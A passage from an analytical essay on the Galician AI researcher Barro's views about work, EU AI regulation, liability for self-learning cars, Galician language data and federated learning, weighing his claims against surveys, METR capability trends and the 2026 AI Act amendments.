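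Profits have come more slowly than Barro and Davenport's urgency suggested. Only 37% of respondents credited AI with any effect on operating profit, about the same as in 2025, although 80% said it made them personally more productive. One explanation, which supports the article, is that if an employee saves an hour a day and the company does not reorganise the work, the hour may go to other tasks. Another is that people overestimate how much time they save.

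Most companies have not followed the advice to redesign work. Deloitte found that 84% had not redesigned jobs around AI, and only 20% considered themselves highly prepared in terms of talent, slightly fewer than a year earlier. The question differs from the one behind the 16%, so the two figures do not show a trend. Leaders named insufficient skills as the biggest barrier to using AI in existing work, which supports the emphasis on training. But neither survey compares similar companies or workers with and without retraining, so the idea that retraining decides who gains remains untested. Both surveys also come from firms that sell advice on reorganising companies.

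The boldest forecast was that AI had only a "minimal" likelihood of replacing managers and professionals in the near term. Since then, machines have become far better at some professional work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On mostly software tasks, this was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. The length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

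The trend is more certain than the 27-hour figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's method and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual differences between people, would change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour task could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

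Professional work also involves a lot of judgement that nobody can check automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, he put the extrapolated task lengths at 33 times those seen at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

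For established managers and professionals, the forecast has mostly held for seven years, longer than "near term" usually means. It looks much less safe for the next seven if the doubling continues. To support their view, Barro and Davenport cited the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who said that people who use AI will replace those who don't. Brynjolfsson later co-wrote the disputed American payroll study, which instead pointed to trouble for young workers.

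Executives whom Deloitte interviewed were worried about beginners too. Their companies were prioritizing the automation of data entry, account reconciliation and basic customer support, where many careers start. Barro and Davenport had noticed an early case in hospitals, where surgeons in training got no hands-on experience with surgical robots. Yet none of their five guidelines is about beginners, so a company could follow all five, train its current staff well and still have nobody to replace them in 20 years.

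## What does he ask of law, and who does he fear will lose out?

Barro's 2019 advice to managers left the response to AI to companies. In his 2025 law article, Barro Ameneiro argues that legal limits on the use of AI are indispensable if it is to benefit as many people as possible. He makes seven requests of lawyers, and three of them are about knowledge:

- Cooperation between disciplines. AI researchers should know the law that affects their field, and lawyers should join AI projects from the start. The University of Santiago's AI degree has an optional three-credit course on law. Barro finds it too short, but minds more that students can skip it.
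- Education. Every law student, not only specialists, should learn enough to interpret and apply the rules on AI.
- Public awareness. Lawyers should help explain to people how the law regulates AI and why.

The other four concern the rules themselves. Barro wants them to be clear and flexible, to settle who is liable for harm, to protect fair competition, and to be similar across countries.

### Why he thinks uncertainty is worse than rules

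Barro considers uncertainty about the rules one of the main obstacles to innovation. He disputes the common claim that regulation is the worst thing for innovation, at least when it is made without qualification.

Suppose a start-up can spend €2 million on software that ranks job applicants and expects €3 million in sales. If a known law adds €400,000 in testing and paperwork, it still makes a profit of €600,000. If there is no law yet but a 40% chance that parliament will ban the product before it sells, expected sales fall to €1.8 million and the project loses money on average. But the argument depends on how much compliance costs. If the known rules cost €1.2 million, the start-up will drop the project. Barro partly concedes this by saying that limits should also be broad and not restrict people unnecessarily.

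He also wants the law to govern uses of AI rather than techniques, because legislators cannot keep rewriting it as the technology changes. A rule about identifying people in the street by their faces, for example, would still apply if engineers replaced neural networks with another method. For the same reason, he is content that the EU AI Act exempts systems built only for scientific research. But he does not want researchers to ignore the law, because if it requires a diagnostic system to explain its answers, someone has to work out how to make opaque neural networks explainable.

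Barro thinks the Act follows this principle "at least in spirit", and reserves judgement on whether its details will stifle innovation. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, clearly depart from the principle. Legislators added them after the 2021 draft. Under these rules, a model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold regulates technique, and it will become outdated if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. But a law that covered only uses would leave a gap, because one model may have thousands of uses and its developer is best placed to test it for dangerous abilities before anyone uses it. Barro doesn't discuss this problem.

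### The case against him

Barro says many of his colleagues reject legal limits, but he reports little of their reasoning beyond a proverb that you can't put gates on open country. A better case would start with the fixed costs of compliance. A €400,000 bill that is trivial for Google could put a university spin-off out of business, so regulation may strengthen the large companies that worry Barro. Legislators also have to guess which uses will prove dangerous, and the late addition of general-purpose models to the Act shows how quickly a guess can go out of date. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates, that its requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, and that this year's amendments are mostly cosmetic.

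Barro answers that rules should be proportionate to the risk. Nobody regulates a sweet like a medicine, and a word processor does not need the same rules as a chatbot for people with psychological problems. This deals with the proverb but only partly with the costs, since a small company may well make a high-risk product. The amendments help somewhat by including wider exemptions for smaller mid-sized companies, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Barro offers no data on the central question of whether uncertainty does more damage than rules, and only cites an opinion article.

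The Act's recent history illustrates the uncertainty he complains about. Its main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the European Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the EU published the final text on 24 July 2026, nine days before the deadline. Companies therefore spent eight months not knowing which date to prepare for, and those that prepared early had paid for work their competitors could postpone.

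| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on AI systems that make intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in employment, education or access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, lists the bans, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the later dates. The Act still ranks systems by risk, in line with Barro's principle, but the duties that matter most for work will take effect 16 months later than planned.

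Barro writes that the AI Act also aims to make the population literate in AI, and that complying with it therefore means giving society enough training to live alongside machines. Article 4, as the EU adopted it in 2024, required much less than this, only that organisations supplying or using AI systems ensure, as far as they could, that their own staff understood those systems. It did not require a bank, for example, to explain anything to a pensioner whose loan application its software had rejected.

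The July amendments also changed this article. The Commission had wanted to replace the duty with encouragement from governments. Some obligation seems to remain, since Digital Policy Alert classes the measure as an organisational requirement and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) still advised companies to document their literacy measures proportionately.

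### Why company ethics are not enough

Barro supports an ethical framework for AI, but not as a substitute for law where compliance must be compulsory. In recent years companies have set up ethics committees and paid for reports, seminars and conferences. He thinks many of these were only "AI ethics-washing", which makes a company look responsible without binding it to anything.

His example is Google, which created an ethics board that was controversial from the start and soon abolished it. Google announced the board of outside advisers on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April, after more than two thousand employees had objected to one of the members. This is weak evidence of ethics-washing, because the board collapsed over its membership before it could do any work. But it shows that a company can close its own ethics board within days, which it cannot do to a court. The employees influenced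 Google more than the board did, but they had no legal power either, and another company could have ignored them.

Barro's own centre, CiTIUS, also relies on a voluntary commitment. He says the centre treats "trustworthy AI" both as a research field and as a compulsory framework for all its research. By his argument, such a commitment is welcome but does not replace outside rules.

### Who answers for a car that learns to drive worse?

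Barro compares AI with medicines, which patients can take with reasonable confidence because someone has tested them and a doctor supervises their use. He says AI can matter as much, but its life cycle is harder to regulate because a system may change after it is sold.

One of his examples is a self-driving car that meets a sudden obstacle. A human driver would have no time to decide consciously, but the car does, so its designers have in effect decided beforehand what it will do. Barro doesn't want each manufacturer to choose by its own criteria. His other example is a car that learns on the road throughout its life. He asks who is responsible if that learning makes it drive worse, but leaves the question open.

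A car that learns from driving could pass every test and brake in time for cyclists when it is sold. If its owner then commuted for a year on a motorway with no cyclists, the car could learn that objects at the roadside are rarely a danger, brake late in a town and injure a cyclist. The owner would have done nothing unusual. The manufacturer could argue that the car was safe when it left the factory, which was a defence under the EU's 1985 product liability directive.

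The revised directive largely removes that defence for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software now counts as a product. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects it. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared later if the defect came from software it still controls, and being able to send updates counts as control. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes.

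So the answer to Barro's question is that the manufacturer is mainly responsible, even if it was not careless. This seems right because the manufacturer, unlike the owner or the cyclist, can limit what the car learns, test the changes or switch learning off. In practice the owner's insurer would often pay the cyclist first and then try to recover the money.

The cyclist still has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. Some cases remain hard, such as those involving an old car that its maker can no longer update. A manufacturer may also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, and there will be long arguments about whether this defence covers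 something a car learned by itself. The AI Act adds little for cars, because separate EU rules govern vehicle approval.

### Who sets the direction of AI

Barro's main worry about power is that large technology companies, especially American ones, control research as well as markets. He says their research now will determine what people consume later and much of how they live, and that their aims are "not precisely the common good". He asks for limits on de facto monopolies and proper protection of intellectual property.

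The two remedies may conflict. Large companies own many patents and can afford to license newspapers and books to train their models, while small developers often cannot. Strict copyright would protect authors, but it might also protect the companies that are already ahead.

Barro faces a shortage of Galician data in the Nós project, which CiTIUS runs with the Instituto da Lingua Galega, the university's Galician language institute. Without the text and speech data that the project collects, machines can make little use of the language. A speech recogniser, for example, needs many hours of recorded Galician with matching text. If nobody collects these recordings, a Galician speaker has to switch to Spanish to dictate a message. Galicia has fewer than three million inhabitants, so a global company has little commercial reason to do this work well.

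Barro says that one of the project's greatest concerns is keeping its text and speech collections legal, and that it works closely with legal scholars in Santiago and Valencia. Without directly accusing anyone, he contrasts this with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's admission that the company could not have built its models while respecting copyright. A project that follows the rules will probably have less text to learn from than one that does not, and this project already had less because it works in a smaller language.

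He also wants countries to harmonise their rules, because large differences make it easier to evade the law and harder for honest companies to work across borders. He cites the ban on biological weapons and the Paris climate agreement as precedents. He rejects the saying that the United States innovates, China copies and Europe regulates, and points out that members of the US Congress proposed 181 bills on AI in 2023, up from 88 in 2022. These were only proposals, so the figures show interest in regulating AI more than actual regulation.

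### The digital divide

Barro has said little on record about how the digital divide varies by age, income or region. The closest source is *La sociedad digital es más desigual* ("Digital society is more unequal"), an article in the economics journal ICE. He is probably its author or one of them, since the two articles the journal lists as other work by the same author are both ones he wrote or co-wrote. According to the abstract, digitalisation, and AI in particular, is amplifying old inequalities and creating new ones amid general indifference or inaction, and the article offers some possible remedies. The abstract does not mention age, income or region.

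The bibliography includes work on wealth inequality, children without internet access at home, and the clustering of generative AI jobs in a few technology hubs. Nothing in it is obviously about older people. Barro did warn in 2020 about low-skilled workers over 45, but he was writing about jobs, not access to technology.

Other sources suggest that the gap is real. Digital Watch's *Growing internet connections mask deep inequalities, says ITU report* gives the International Telecommunication Union's estimate that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. Sánchez Valle (2025), in *Inteligencia artificial, una oportunidad para la inclusión de los mayores*, writes that the age divide persists and is changing with AI, and that education combined with other measures can close it. The role of education would fit Barro's emphasis on literacy, although a course does not help someone who can't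 afford a connection.

### Learning together without sharing data

With José Miguel Burés and Roberto Iglesias, Barro explains how federated learning works in a chapter of *Ingeniería de la inteligencia artificial responsable* (2026), a book that Amparo Alonso Betanzos, Daniel Peña and colleagues edited for Funcas. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. A central server sends every device the same starting model.
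2. Each device trains the model on its own data.
3. The devices send back their adjusted models, which are sets of numbers, and keep the data.
4. The server combines the adjusted models into a new shared one.
5. The server sends this to the devices, and the process repeats until the model is good enough.

The chapter illustrates this with three devices that each fit a straight line to their own data. Similarly, three smart thermostats could learn how many minutes of heating a house needs for each extra degree, all starting from a model that predicts 10 minutes.

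| House | Heating records | Minutes per degree after local training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 12 |
| B | 300 | 8 |
| C | 100 | 15 |

The best-known method, Federated Averaging, weights each device by its share of the data. The new shared figure is (100 × 12 + 300 × 8 + 100 × 15) ÷ 500, or 10.2 minutes. The server never receives data on when anyone was at home. A real model may have millions of such numbers, but the server averages each one the same way.

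Google has used federated learning to improve the suggestions on its phone keyboard. Phones learn new words from what people type, but the text stays on the phone. A model would learn very slowly from one person's typing, so every user benefits from what the others type. Barro's group has used federated learning to recognise from a phone's motion sensors when its owner is walking, even if the phone is in a pocket or a backpack.

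According to the paper, pooling all the data in one place is almost always better than federated learning if an organisation can do it. Federated learning also does not guarantee privacy, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct personal data from the updates. Encryption can hide each device's update from the server, but it takes more computing. Adding random noise makes reconstruction harder but usually reduces accuracy. A malicious participant can also send false updates to spoil the model, and the server cannot inspect the data behind them. Because phones lose power or connection, only some of them take part in each round.

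Barro and his co-authors think the hardest problem may be that participants' data differ. In the thermostat example, House C needs 60 minutes to warm up by four degrees, but the shared model allows about 41, so its owner wakes up to a cold room. One solution is to let each device adapt the shared model to its own circumstances.

Data also change over time. A colder winter gives the thermostat unfamiliar temperatures, although the house still needs the same heating per degree. New insulation is worse for the model, because the temperatures look familiar but the old answer is now wrong. According to the paper, existing methods work poorly when the relationship between temperature and heating differs between houses and also changes over time. A remedy may require every participant to keep supplying new examples with the correct answers, which is often too expensive. The research group has had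 better results by reducing the influence of participants whose updates don't fit the common aim, but so far only in simulations.

Outside phones, most applications of federated learning are still prototypes. Health studies, for example, often involve only a few hospitals. The paper nevertheless calls the technique a great opportunity for sectors such as health and banking.

Federated learning does less about the concentration of power. Whoever runs the server chooses the task, the model and how to combine the updates, although the book's editors call the approach a collective and "democratic" effort. Millions of people contribute to the keyboard's model, but Google controls the result. Google researchers also founded the field in 2016 and 2017, which supports Barro's point about who sets the direction of research. However, the chapter cites a count of 3,107 articles in which China published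 far more than the United States, and the ten most productive organisations were all Chinese.

Federated learning would also make Barro's liability puzzle harder to solve. The paper acknowledges that it is difficult to reconstruct which devices shaped a given version of a model, and with what data. If a fleet of cars learned together in this way and one of them hit a cyclist, the manufacturer would still be the obvious party to sue, but even its engineers might struggle to find out which cars' data had led to the mistake.
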